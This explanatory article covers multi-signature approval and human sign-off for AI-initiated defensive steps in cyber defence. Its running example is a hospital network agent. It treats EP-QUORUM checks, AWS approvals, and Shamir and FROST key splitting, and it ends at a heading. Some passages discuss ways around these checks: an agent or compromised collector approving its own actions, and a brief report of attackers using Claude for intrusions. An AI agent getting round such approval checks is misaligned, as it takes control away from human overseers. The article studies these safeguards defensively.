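# Multi-party approval of high-consequence automated actions, and human sign-off on defensive steps started by AI

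## Multi-party approval and automated defence: the background

Multi-party approval requires several people to agree before an action goes ahead. Banks use it to guard vaults, armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, and companies use it for commands that could wipe or disable their computer systems. In each case, the action could do serious harm, so nobody wants it to depend on one person's honesty or alertness.

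Multi-party approval faces a new problem in computer defence, where AI systems can now detect what looks like an attack on a network and respond to it themselves. Some responses are as disruptive as an attack. An *AI-initiated defensive step* is an action, such as cutting a machine off from the network, that an AI system selects and starts in order to stop or limit harm. *Human sign-off* is a person's approval of one specific action before it happens. Whether every AI-initiated defensive step should need human sign-off depends a good deal on what can go wrong while the system waits for an answer.

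### The hospital example

Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, monitors a hospital's network. At three in the morning, it detects that a workstation in radiology has rewritten several thousand files in a few minutes, and that an administrator's account has logged in from that workstation to two other machines. This could be the early stage of an attack by ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key, or it could be a clumsy backup job that someone forgot to announce. The agent proposes disconnecting the servers that hold the patient records. Limiting an attack's spread in this way is called *containment*.

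The hospital can act, wait or refuse. If it acts, the wards spend some hours working on paper, and in that time a doctor may be unable to look up an allergy or a current dose. The disruption to patients is the same whether the attack is real or the alarm is a *false positive* (an alarm with no threat behind it), but acting saves the records only if the attack is real.

Waiting means leaving the servers connected while someone wakes an analyst. If the alarm is false, this is clearly the better choice, because the analyst finds the backup job and the servers have stayed connected. In a real attack, the damage depends on how fast the software spreads, and it can be severe. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes WannaCry as the fastest-spreading ransomware in history. WannaCry exploited a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol to spread between computers and networks without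 anyone directing it. It reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because someone activated its kill switch.

The servers stay connected permanently if the analyst refuses to approve disconnecting them or sleeps through the phone call. That is the right outcome if there is no attack. If there is one, the wards will have to use paper records anyway, probably for much longer, and the hospital may never recover some of its data.

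### What k-of-n approval is, and what it is not

Under *k-of-n approval*, an action goes ahead only if at least k (the threshold) of n eligible approvers agree. If the hospital requires approval from any two of the five people on its list, it has a 2-of-5 rule, and ten different pairs could authorise the shutdown. Ordinary sign-off by one person is the case where k = 1. If k = n, everyone must agree, so the action is blocked if even one approver can't be reached.

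People often confuse k-of-n approval with *separation of duties*, which gives different people different stages of one piece of work. In bookkeeping, according to the University of Florida's *Separation of Duties Overview*, the person who initiates a transaction should ideally not also approve it, record it, reconcile it, handle the asset or review the reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the idea to computers. Its control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces, keeps the staff who administer access controls from also administering the audits. Under k-of-n approval, by contrast, the approvers all have the same job, which is to decide whether a particular action should happen.

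The distinction matters when a machine proposes the action. If the agent proposes disconnecting the servers and one analyst clicks "yes", the hospital has separated initiating from approving, but only one person has judged whether to shut them down. If the analyst sees only the agent's own summary of the evidence, that person can hardly make an independent judgment.

*Later review* is a weaker safeguard. Someone examines the action after it has happened and may fix a bad rule or discipline whoever misused it. The prospect of review probably makes people more careful, but by the time the review takes place, the wards have already spent hours without records.

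### From the vault to the command line

The two-person rule, which is k-of-n approval with k = 2, began as a way to protect financial assets and limit liability, though most people picture it as two officers turning keys in a missile silo. Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, documents this origin using more than a century of journals, news stories and court decisions. The rule prevents any one person from reaching the asset alone. For example, one employee might know part of a vault combination and a colleague the rest.

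Pedersen opens with two robberies in which splitting vault access between two people failed. In November 1983, six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each held keys and part of the combination. An employee working with the gang had already identified the two guards. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both of them, got the vault open, and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in December 2004, criminals threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials who had keys to the vault, and the officials let them in after closing time. The criminals took £26.5 million.

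Splitting a vault's combination between two employees protects it against one dishonest employee, but much less against someone who can influence both at once. In computing, one person can do this, because two approvers who read the same false information on the same screen can both approve the wrong thing in good faith. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or deception makes several approvers err together.

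Nuclear forces apply the same rule with more hardware. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. It also gives the US Air Force's aim, which is to stop anyone acting alone from doing something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. That aim covers honest mistakes as well as treachery.

Computer security calls the rule *dual authorisation*. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies work from, lets each organisation choose which privileged commands need it. Two authorised people must approve each of these commands before it runs, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The catalogue also includes dual authorisation in its controls on audit records and on changes to system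 configurations. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders.

That purpose only partly fits the hospital case. The analyst at three in the morning worries mainly that the agent has misread a backup job or been misled by signs an intruder planted, and less that it is deliberately working against the hospital. The argument for human sign-off therefore has to rest mainly on catching mistakes, and multi-party approval's record of stopping thieves is little evidence that it does so.

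The old cases are also a poor guide because their default outcome is safe when approvers are slow or absent. A vault that stays shut overnight costs the bank almost nothing, and a missile that stays in its silo on an ordinary day harms nobody. But when the hospital is under a real attack, the disaster happens unless someone approves a response in time. NIST tells organisations, in general terms, to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response.

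### Defensive steps in order of consequence

"Defensive step" covers everything from sending a message to breaking into a stranger's computer. The table runs from the mildest step to the gravest.

| Step | In the hospital | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | The agent pages the on-call analyst | Some sleep, and some attention to the next alert |
| 2. Block an address | The firewall drops traffic to an outside server | Any legitimate service at that address, such as a laboratory's results feed |
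| 3. Isolate one machine | The radiology workstation loses its network connection | One room cannot work normally |
| 4. Disable accounts | The administrator's login stops working | People lose access everywhere they use the account, perhaps including those needed for the response |
| 5. Shut down a service | The patient-record servers go offline | Every ward works on paper |
| 6. Change production software | The agent patches the live record system | Faults that may be subtle, lasting and hard to trace |
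| 7. Act on someone else's system | The agent deletes files on a server the attacker is using | Damage to a third party, who may be another victim, and possibly a crime |

The order is only typical. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a better test for individual cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's framework judges an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Adding a firewall rule is only step 2, but one of Chismon's examples of a defensive action gone wrong is a rule that breaks a business function. Disabling a single account can also be more serious than it looks. If the account belongs to someone who poses a high risk, NIST calls for close coordination between system administrators, legal staff, human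 resources and authorising officials.

The agent's proposal shows how the table can mislead. Disconnecting the patient-record servers is technically step 3 repeated a few times, but its effect on the hospital is that of step 5. A permission that reads "the agent may isolate machines" would cover it, unless the permission also listed which machines. The hospital can reverse the disconnection with a single command, but reconnecting the servers would not help a patient who received the wrong drug in the meantime.

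### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated action. With a human *in the loop*, the system proposes an action and a person approves it before it happens, which is human sign-off. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene, though someone may read the log later.

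The first two differ in practice when the analyst does not answer. The servers stay connected if the analyst is in the loop, but the system disconnects them if the analyst is on the loop. An analyst on the loop also needs enough time to intervene. Disconnecting a server may take a second, which is too fast for a person to interrupt, so they can only undo it afterwards.

Much automated defence today needs no AI agent. Security teams write *playbooks*, which are fixed scripts such as "if a machine shows this pattern, isolate it and open a ticket". A playbook can take mild steps with people out of the loop and wait for a person's approval before grave ones, so a single hospital may have people in all three positions. Even when a playbook runs unattended, a person has read the rule beforehand and can work out what it will do. That person has approved a class of actions, which is weaker than signing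 off on each one but still gives some human control.

An AI agent can occupy the same three positions, but it selects the step itself, so nobody may have considered that particular action in advance. According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), most current approaches to autonomous defence train an agent by trial and error in simulated networks. The resulting agents are good at quick tactical choices, such as picking a containment action or adjusting a firewall rule under time pressure, but they struggle with unfamiliar networks and with reasoning that depends on context. In the hospital, most of the problem is context, such as whether anyone scheduled a backup tonight and which wards cannot manage on paper.

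### Where AI-run defence stands in late 2026

Automated attacks create pressure to remove people from defensive decisions. Dotterrer and colleagues of the US Army Cyber Institute describe an attack that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to direct open-source penetration-testing tools, which security professionals use to probe their clients' defences. Despite errors in its reasoning, the model compromised several networks at once with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack.

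"Autonomous" slightly overstates it, since people still intervened to a limited extent. As late as July 2026, the NCSC had not detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system (Asokan, 2026, *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*). But AI systems have been getting closer to that point. Martin notes that in security tests that summer, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A December post was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

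Britain plans to respond with Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents. The director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, set out the idea in May 2026. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reported hopes that it would be running within five years. The NCSC followed in July with a fuller plan that gave no timeline. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The plan has six functions, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not.

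The plan extends far down the table above. At the mild end, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists automated blocking of known malicious domains across the whole country. At the other end, ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes agents with the system owners' authority to make "significant real-time changes". Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that owners, government bodies or regulators would set the parameters, and that the agents would not necessarily need a person to intervene within them. Such a set of permitted actions, targets and durations is an *autonomy envelope*. A hospital that joined on those terms could approve the envelope months ahead, and the agent would decide when to act.

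Security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the ambition but doubted it would be achieved. One argued that old equipment and slow patching will keep defence from running at machine speed. Another pointed out that organisations breached today mostly fail on basics such as using strong passwords.

Chismon's September post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. A failed attempt may do the attacker little harm, whereas a defender works on live systems that people depend on. Chismon thinks that, for now, a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that organisations should begin with low-risk uses such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. Joint guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, as summarised in New Business, also tells organisations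 to start small and give agents only low-risk tasks. A hospital following this advice today would let its agent page the analyst but leave the patient-record servers to a person. In November, the *Cyber Shield* chapter of the NCSC's annual review (2026) still described the project as a programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response.

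## What makes a set of approvals valid

If a hospital requires two of three people to approve a server shutdown, software has to check whether two of them have done so. It receives digital signatures, each showing only that someone used a particular approver's secret key on a particular message. This is a *multi-signature* scheme, in which each approver signs with a separate key and the verifier counts the signatures. Such schemes are simple to create, as Hallam-Baker (2020) points out in *Threshold Signatures Using Ed25519 and Ed448*, but someone has to separately specify the rule for accepting the signatures. With a careless rule, two genuine signatures could authorise a shutdown even if one employee made both, or if the approvers made them last week for a different server.

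Schrock (2026) sets out a careful rule for AI agents in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal from one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and not an IETF standard. Revision 04 is dated 6 September 2026 and expires in March 2027. Three test programs in different programming languages agree on which sets of approvals to accept, but the same team maintains all three, and Schrock doesn't count their agreement as independent evidence. The draft is therefore useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong.

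### The checks

Schrock's example policy requires three officials to approve in a fixed order: Rivera, a programme officer; then Chen, an authorising official; then Okafor, an inspector general. All three must sign within 900 seconds (15 minutes). The set of approvals is valid only if it passes every check.

Each approver signs with a key on a device such as a phone or a security key, and the device must first verify its user, typically by fingerprint or PIN. This stops anyone without the device from forging an approval. One invalid signature makes the whole set invalid, even if there are enough valid ones without it. An attacker could therefore block an action by submitting a bad signature, so the software that collects approvals must check each one on arrival and discard any that fail. Schrock also requires this.

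*Action binding* ties each approval to the exact action. The software turns the full description of the action into a hash, a short string that changes if any detail changes, and each approver's signature covers that hash. An agent can't collect approvals to disconnect a radiology workstation and use them to disconnect the patient-record servers, because the two actions have different hashes.

Binding only works if the description is complete. The related rules proposed in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) don't allow approval of an action while any target or setting remains open, so a request to "isolate whichever machines turn out to be infected" would fail. This is awkward for containment, because the list of infected machines may grow while the approvers are reading it. The agent then has to ask again for each new machine, unless the hospital has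 approved a whole class of actions in advance.

Approvers also have to be listed for the specific action, in the right role. A hospital's finance director may have a valid key and the authority to approve large payments, but neither entitles them to approve a server shutdown.

The approvers must be different people, and none of them may have proposed the action. Otherwise an official who temporarily holds two posts could approve twice. The software compares keys as well as names, because someone could register one phone under two names. It rejects the set if any two approvals come from the same key. A person who registers two phones under two names could still approve twice. The software can't detect this from the signatures, so whoever registers the approvers must verify their identities.

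A set of approvals must meet the threshold, and a partial set authorises nothing. If Rivera and Chen have signed but Okafor hasn't, the agent can't carry out a smaller or temporary version of the action in the meantime.

Where the policy sets an order, each approver has to match the next place on the list. Oddly, this means an ordered 2-of-3 rule accepts only the first two people on the list. If the order is Rivera, Chen, Okafor, then Chen and Okafor could not authorise the action together.

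The *approval window* is the time within which all the required approvals must arrive. Suppose Rivera signs at 10:00 and Chen at 10:06. If Okafor signs at 10:14, 840 seconds after Rivera, the set is valid. If Okafor signs at 10:16, the gap is 960 seconds and all three have to start again. Once Rivera and Chen have signed, an attacker needs only Okafor's key to get the action approved, and the window limits how long the attacker has to get it. The window doesn't limit how long Rivera takes to respond, because the clock starts at the first signature.

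A set of approvals must also work only once. Suppose the hospital disconnects its record servers at 03:15, learns that the alarm was false, and reconnects them at 05:00. If the approvals still worked, anyone with a copy could take the servers down again at noon. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), the Schrock draft that EP-QUORUM builds on, makes an authorisation permanently unusable once someone has used or refused it.

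Finally, the software has to *fail closed*, which means refusing the action whenever any check fails or is unclear, for example because a signature is missing, the policy is garbled or a condition is unrecognised. Schrock calls this the only safe default. That is right for deleting backups, but much less clearly right for containment, where doing nothing can be the dangerous choice. The approval software may well run on the network under attack, and if the attack knocks it out, failing closed means nobody can use it to approve any containment.

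### A 2-of-3 policy for the hospital

The hospital would probably drop the fixed order so that whoever wakes up first can sign first. Suppose its policy for disconnecting the patient-record servers requires approval within 900 seconds from any two of the on-call security analyst, the IT operations manager and the duty clinical manager. The agent sends its request at 03:02, and the analyst approves at 03:04. The table shows some possible outcomes, with the draft's label for each failure.

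| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| The clinical manager approves at 03:11 | Valid: two eligible people, 420 seconds apart |
| Nobody else answers | Invalid: `under_threshold` |
| The analyst approves again from a second phone | Invalid: `duplicate_human` |
| Someone approves under the operations manager's name, using the analyst's phone | Invalid: `duplicate_key` |
| A doctor on the ward approves at 03:08 | Invalid: `wrong_role` |
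| The clinical manager approves at 03:11, but the agent then adds the pharmacy server to the order | Invalid: `action_mismatch` |
| The operations manager approves at 03:20 | Invalid: `window_exceeded` |

The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice. Both people approved disconnecting the servers, but the second approval came sixteen minutes after the first, so they have to begin a new set. A longer window would avoid this, but it would also give an intruder more time to steal the missing approval. The hospital would also need a separate clock that starts with the alarm. Otherwise, if all three people sleep through the alarm, the 900-second window never starts and the hospital gets no warning that its approval process has failed.

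### Proving who approved first

The order of approvals matters when later approvers are supposed to check earlier ones. An inspector general who signs last can see that the other two officials have committed themselves, whereas one who signs first may be approving something they haven't looked at yet. Until revision 04, a flaw in the draft's method of proving the order let people sign in reverse.

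Each approver signs a form containing the action's hash, the approver's identity and the time. Call Rivera's, Chen's and Okafor's forms C1, C2 and C3, and their signatures s1, s2 and s3. Up to revision 03, which Schrock published in July 2026, each form after the first contained a hash of the form before it:

- C2 contained hash(C1)
- C3 contained hash(C2)

The chain of forms doesn't prove the order of signing, because a form can exist before anyone signs it. A dishonest organiser could fill in C1 with a stated time of 10:00, put its hash in C2 and the hash of C2 in C3, and then ask Okafor to sign first, Chen second and Rivera last. If the organiser presented the approvals in the official order, every signature would be genuine and every hash would match. The stated times would also be in the right order, because the organiser typed them in.

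Revision 04 includes the signature in what each later form must contain:

- C2 contains hash(C1, s1)
- C3 contains hash(C2, s2)

Now nobody can finish writing Chen's form until Rivera has signed, because nobody can predict Rivera's signature. Okafor's form has to wait for Chen's signature for the same reason. This assumes that nobody can forge signatures or break the hash function, an assumption most computer security already depends on.

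The repair proves the order of the signatures but not when any of them was made. It also can't show that Okafor looked at the earlier approvals before signing. Schrock doesn't claim a formal proof of the new method. Organisations can't convert old chains by relabelling them, so their approvers would have to sign again. The protection is also optional, and Schrock's three-official example doesn't turn it on. That policy checks only each official's place on the list and the times stated in the forms, so an organiser could still collect the signatures in reverse order.

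### Checking again at the moment of action

An approval system usually has a collector, which requests and gathers signatures, and an executor, which carries out the action. In the hospital, the executor might be the program that controls the network switches. Although the collector has already checked each signature, the executor should not act solely on a message from the collector that the action is approved, because an intruder who controls the collector could send that message without any signatures. In the hospital, the collector might also be part of the AI agent, in which case the executor would be relying on the same agent whose judgment the approvers were supposed to check.

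Schrock therefore requires the executor to run the full set of checks itself. It must also get the policy and the approvers' registered keys from a source it trusts. If it relied on a policy that arrived with the signatures, an attacker could send one that named the attacker as the only required approver. The approvers' signatures also cover a hash of the policy, so nobody can collect approvals under one policy and use them under another.

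The same reasoning applies to agents' permissions in general. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for checking an agent's authority each time it uses a tool. They draw on the old security principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access when it happens. A system that instead gives the agent a broad credential at the start and trusts it from then on has no later check to catch an action that nobody intended to allow.

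Circumstances can also change between approval and action. The rules that Wu and colleagues propose require the executor to confirm that the policy, the evidence and other relevant facts still match those behind the original decision. If they don't, a new decision is needed. This would help the hospital if someone found the unannounced backup job just after the second approval. During a real attack, however, new alerts may arrive every few seconds. If each one counted as a change in the evidence, the approvals would keep lapsing and the servers would stay on the network. The hospital would have to decide in advance which changes require a new decision, such as someone cancelling the alarm.

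The executor also has to enforce the rule that each approval works only once. Approval messages commonly carry a *nonce*, a value that distinguishes one approval from another. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce doesn't prevent reuse by itself, because something still has to record that the approval has been used. The executor must check the approval, record its use and carry out the action as one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrived together, the executor could accept both before recording that the approval had been used.

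Wu and colleagues tested their version by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorisation. In each of 100 runs, exactly one attempt succeeded. The test used a simplified money transfer and kept all the records in one program's memory, so it is weak evidence about an approval system spread across several machines, where keeping a single up-to-date record is harder.

### When an approver refuses

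An approver who thinks the alarm is false can refuse the request or ignore it. If the system records only approvals, nobody can later tell a refusal from a missed call. Schrock treats refusal as a decision that the approver signs in the same way as an approval. A review the next morning could then establish that the analyst refused at 03:06 rather than missed the call. The refusal is also final for that authorisation, so nobody can later turn it into an approval.

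Designs differ on whether one person's refusal blocks an action that enough others approve. In the approval product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a refusal has the same effect as a missing vote. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* gives the example of a team of five with a threshold of three. The operation runs automatically on the third approval, even if the other two people haven't answered, and an approver who never answers counts as having rejected it. In *quorum*, a small open-source service by the developer cmars that grants requests once enough people agree, any participant's refusal is a veto. EP-QUORUM's checks on the set concern only approvals, and Schrock leaves the organisation that relies on them to decide how much weight to give a recorded refusal.

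Suppose the hospital's analyst recognises the backup job and refuses, while the two managers, who know less about backups, approve. If a refusal counts only as a missing vote, the servers go offline and the wards lose their records. A veto would keep the servers running, but it would also let one mistaken analyst block the response to a real attack. An intruder could also use the veto to stop the disconnection by stealing one approver's key instead of two.

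A veto therefore suits actions that can safely wait, such as deleting old backups, but is harder to justify for containment. For containment, the hospital could instead show the managers the analyst's refusal and the reason for it before they decide. This only works if the analyst refuses in time. If the action runs automatically on the second approval, the servers may go offline while the analyst spends five minutes confirming that the backup job is real.

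### Approval systems in use

AWS (2025) launched Multi-party approval for protected backup vaults. It is meant for customers who have lost control of their main account, or fear they have. They can set up a clean account, and the approval team decides whether that account can access the backups. The product also covers a few other operations, including changes to the certificates that a payment system trusts. A hospital could use it to help recover its records after a ransomware attack, but it would be a poor way to approve disconnecting the servers during one, since AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises that it may not suit operations that need to happen immediately.

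Each AWS approval team has between three and twenty approvers, and AWS tells customers to require at least two approvals. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires 24 hours after someone makes it. This period starts earlier than the one in EP-QUORUM, so it does limit the total wait. Once enough approvers agree, the operation runs only if the requester still has permission. AWS checks this so that team approval adds to ordinary access controls without replacing them.

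Changes to an approval team need the existing team's approval. This stops an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account from replacing the approvers with accomplices. It also slows legitimate changes. According to AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval*, a change that adds people can take up to 48 hours, though the existing team keeps working in the meantime.

Administrators who managed approvers' logins could originally get around the product's check that approvers were different people by resetting an approver's credentials and voting as that person. Comparing names or keys would not have caught this, because an administrator could use a different approver's identity for each vote. AWS (2026) responded in February by sending a six-digit code to the approver's registered email address. The approver must enter the code within ten minutes to cast a vote. This helps only if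 the administrator can't also read the approvers' email.

An approval team can also fail because members leave or stop paying attention. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more requests without a response. In March 2026 it added test requests to check whether approvers can be reached, and recommended running them every 90 days (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). A hospital would learn more from a test at three in the morning, when approvers may be harder to reach, than from one at lunchtime.

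If too few active approvers remain, the customer needs AWS's help. AWS's *Troubleshooting* requires the approval team to have failed to approve a request before recovery can begin. The customer then opens a support ticket with a statement of the business impact and a new list of approvers, and AWS decides whether to restore the team. If the request failed because approvers didn't respond, the customer may have to wait the full 24 hours before opening the ticket. The procedure also creates a way around the approvers through AWS's support staff, so the protection depends partly on how well those staff can tell a real customer from an impostor.

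Other products allow much longer than Schrock's fifteen minutes. Fireblocks, whose customers hold and transfer digital assets, gives its group of administrators seven days to approve a request, according to its *Approval and signing notification expiration*, although the two time limits may not start at the same point. A week may be reasonable for planned changes to an account, but it is too long for containment at a hospital.

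Anthropic uses a smaller version of the rule to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. According to its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security measures, which protect its more capable models, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. In its roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic commits to protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones, though the methods may change.

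Anthropic calls this two-party control, but in k-of-n terms the threshold is one, because the employee who makes the request isn't an approver. The hospital's 2-of-3 policy is stricter, since it requires two people in addition to the agent. Anthropic's approval also covers access for a period, not one exact action. The second party can judge whether the employee has a good reason for access, but doesn't approve each action the employee then takes. That may be the only practical arrangement for someone who needs to work with the weights for an afternoon, but an AI agent can take thousands of actions in that time, so approving its access for a period would lose most of the benefit of action binding.

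### What valid approvals can't prove

A valid set of approvals proves that someone used the right keys on the right action under the right policy, but not that the approvers understood what they were approving. People can't read a hash, so they depend on a screen to show what it stands for. A compromised collector could show the clinical manager a request to isolate one workstation while the phone signs the hash for the patient-record servers. It could also show different approvers different accounts of the evidence. Schrock recommends that verifiers report such differences where the signed forms reveal them, and that later approvers in high-value cases see the earlier decisions. Neither measure helps if all the approvers see the same false evidence or are too tired to read what they are shown.

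Valid approvals also don't prove that the approvers consented freely. The two Northern Bank officials whom robbers coerced in 2004 were authorized and held the necessary keys. If the bank had required digital signatures, they could have supplied a set that passed every check in the draft. A threshold makes coercion harder only if criminals can't reach enough approvers at once.

Collusion defeats the checks in the same way. If the analyst and the operations manager both want to sabotage the hospital, their two approvals satisfy a 2-of-3 policy, and Schrock forbids implementers of the draft from describing it as collusion-proof. Investigators could at least use the signatures to identify which approvers' keys authorised the shutdown. That may deter employees who plan to stay at the hospital, but it won't deter an intruder with stolen keys, since the record will point to the keys' owners.

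## Splitting a signing key among several holders

A rule that requires several signatures is only as reliable as the software that counts them. If an intruder changes the hospital's policy from 2-of-3 to 1-of-3, one stolen key is enough to shut down the servers. An organisation can instead split a single signing key into *shares*, so that nobody can make a valid signature with fewer than k of them. The network equipment then only has to recognise one key, and its settings contain no threshold that an intruder could lower.

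### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six can open but no five can. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. For a 2-of-3 scheme the curve is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, chooses a line whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line.

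A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose the secret is 11 and the dealer picks a slope at random and gets 4. The line is 11 + 4x, and the hospital's three approvers receive these shares:

- The analyst (x = 1) gets 11 + 4 = 15.
- The operations manager (x = 2) gets 11 + 8 = 19, which becomes 2.
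- The clinical manager (x = 3) gets 11 + 12 = 23, which becomes 6.

Any two holders can recover the secret. The line goes from 15 at the analyst's point to 2 at the operations manager's, a change of −13. This is the same as 4 modulo 17, so the slope is 4. One step back from the analyst's point gives the secret, 15 − 4 = 11.

The analyst's share alone reveals nothing about the secret. A share of 15 fits a secret of 0 if the slope is 15, a secret of 1 if the slope is 14, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. The dealer chose the slope at random, so every secret is equally likely. In ordinary arithmetic, an analyst who knew the slope was positive could tell from a share of 15 that the secret was below 15. Real schemes use numbers far too large to guess, and a scheme with a threshold k above two uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

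Shamir suggests using the scheme for a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between cheques the device contains no secrets, so nobody has to protect it from inspection.

However, the device holds the whole key while it is signing. If an intruder has altered the device to keep a copy, they can sign any number of cheques after a single legitimate one. The hospital would be rebuilding its key during a suspected attack, quite possibly on a computer the attacker already controls.

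### FROST: signing without rebuilding the key

A *threshold signature* is a single signature that can be made only when enough holders of parts of one key cooperate. The holders never bring their shares together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one way to make them. Their document, RFC 9591, comes from the IETF's research counterpart and is not an internet standard. Signing works as follows:

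1. **Key shares.** Each holder has a share of the key, as in Shamir's scheme. Either a trusted dealer creates the key, splits it and deletes the original, or the holders generate their shares jointly so that no dealer ever has the whole key.
2. **Commitments.** Each participating holder's device generates two secret random numbers. It sends the coordinator, a program that relays messages, a *commitment* to each one. This is a value that others can use in their calculations without being able to work out the number behind it.
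3. **Partial signatures.** The coordinator sends every device the message and the full list of commitments. Each device computes a partial signature from its share, its random numbers, the message and the list, and then deletes the random numbers.
4. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and should check the total against the group's public key before releasing it.

The small example shows why addition is enough. In simplified form, a partial signature is r + w × share × c. Here r is the holder's random number, c is a number computed partly from the message, and w is a weight that depends on who is taking part. For the analyst and the operations manager the weights are 2 and −1, because 2 × 15 − 1 × 2 = 28, which becomes the secret, 11. Let c be 3 and the random numbers 5 and 9:

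- The analyst's device computes 5 + 2 × 15 × 3 = 95, which becomes 10.
- The operations manager's device computes 9 − 1 × 2 × 3 = 3.
- The total is 13.

Someone who held the whole key, 11, and used the random number 5 + 9 = 14 would get 14 + 11 × 3 = 47, which also becomes 13. The two devices have produced the same signature without either of them ever containing the whole key.

The random numbers hide the shares, so the devices must never use them twice, because reuse can let an attacker work out the key. The full scheme gives each holder two random numbers and ties them to the message and the list of commitments, which blocks a kind of forgery that worked against earlier designs. Under its assumptions, an attacker who takes over the coordinator and k − 1 of the holders still cannot forge a signature. In the 2-of-3 case, that means the coordinator and one approver.

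### Threshold signatures or multi-signatures?

A FROST signature looks exactly like one person's signature, so equipment that already checks a common type of signature called Ed25519 can check the FROST version without modification. But the executor can't identify who signed, so it can't run most of the checks in the previous section, such as whether the approvers were different people in the right roles. With a multi-signature, the executor can examine each approver's signature. A hospital using FROST could keep the partial signatures, which the coordinator can check against each holder's public information, but it would have to store that record separately and protect it.

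Replacing a holder is easier with a split key in one respect, because the public key stays the same and only the shares change. With multi-signatures, every system that checks approvals needs an updated list of keys. Shamir notes that the dealer can draw a new line through the same secret. If the new line is 11 + 9x, the operations manager's share becomes 12. A former analyst who kept the old share of 15 and stole the new 12 would calculate a secret of 1 instead of 11. However, two former employees who kept their old shares could still recover 11, because the secret hasn't changed. The hospital would then need a new key and would have to update its equipment.

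Approvers using a multi-signature can each sign alone when the request arrives, but checking the result takes more work as the number of approvers grows. FROST produces one short signature for the executor to check, though the holders' devices must exchange two rounds of messages to create it.

Those rounds make FROST easier to stall. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that one selected participant can block a signature by sending a malformed partial signature or by not answering. Suppose the coordinator selects the analyst and the operations manager, and the operations manager's phone loses its connection after the first round. The clinical manager can't step in, because the analyst's partial signature depends on the original list of participants, so the coordinator has to start again with a new pair. With a multi-signature, the analyst's approval would still count and the clinical manager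 could add another. An additional protocol called ROAST can keep FROST going when participants misbehave, but it adds complexity.

For the hospital, multi-signatures seem better for recording approvals, since they show who agreed and still work when some people don't answer. Key splitting is more useful for protecting the key used to sign commands that the equipment will accept.

### NIST's threshold project

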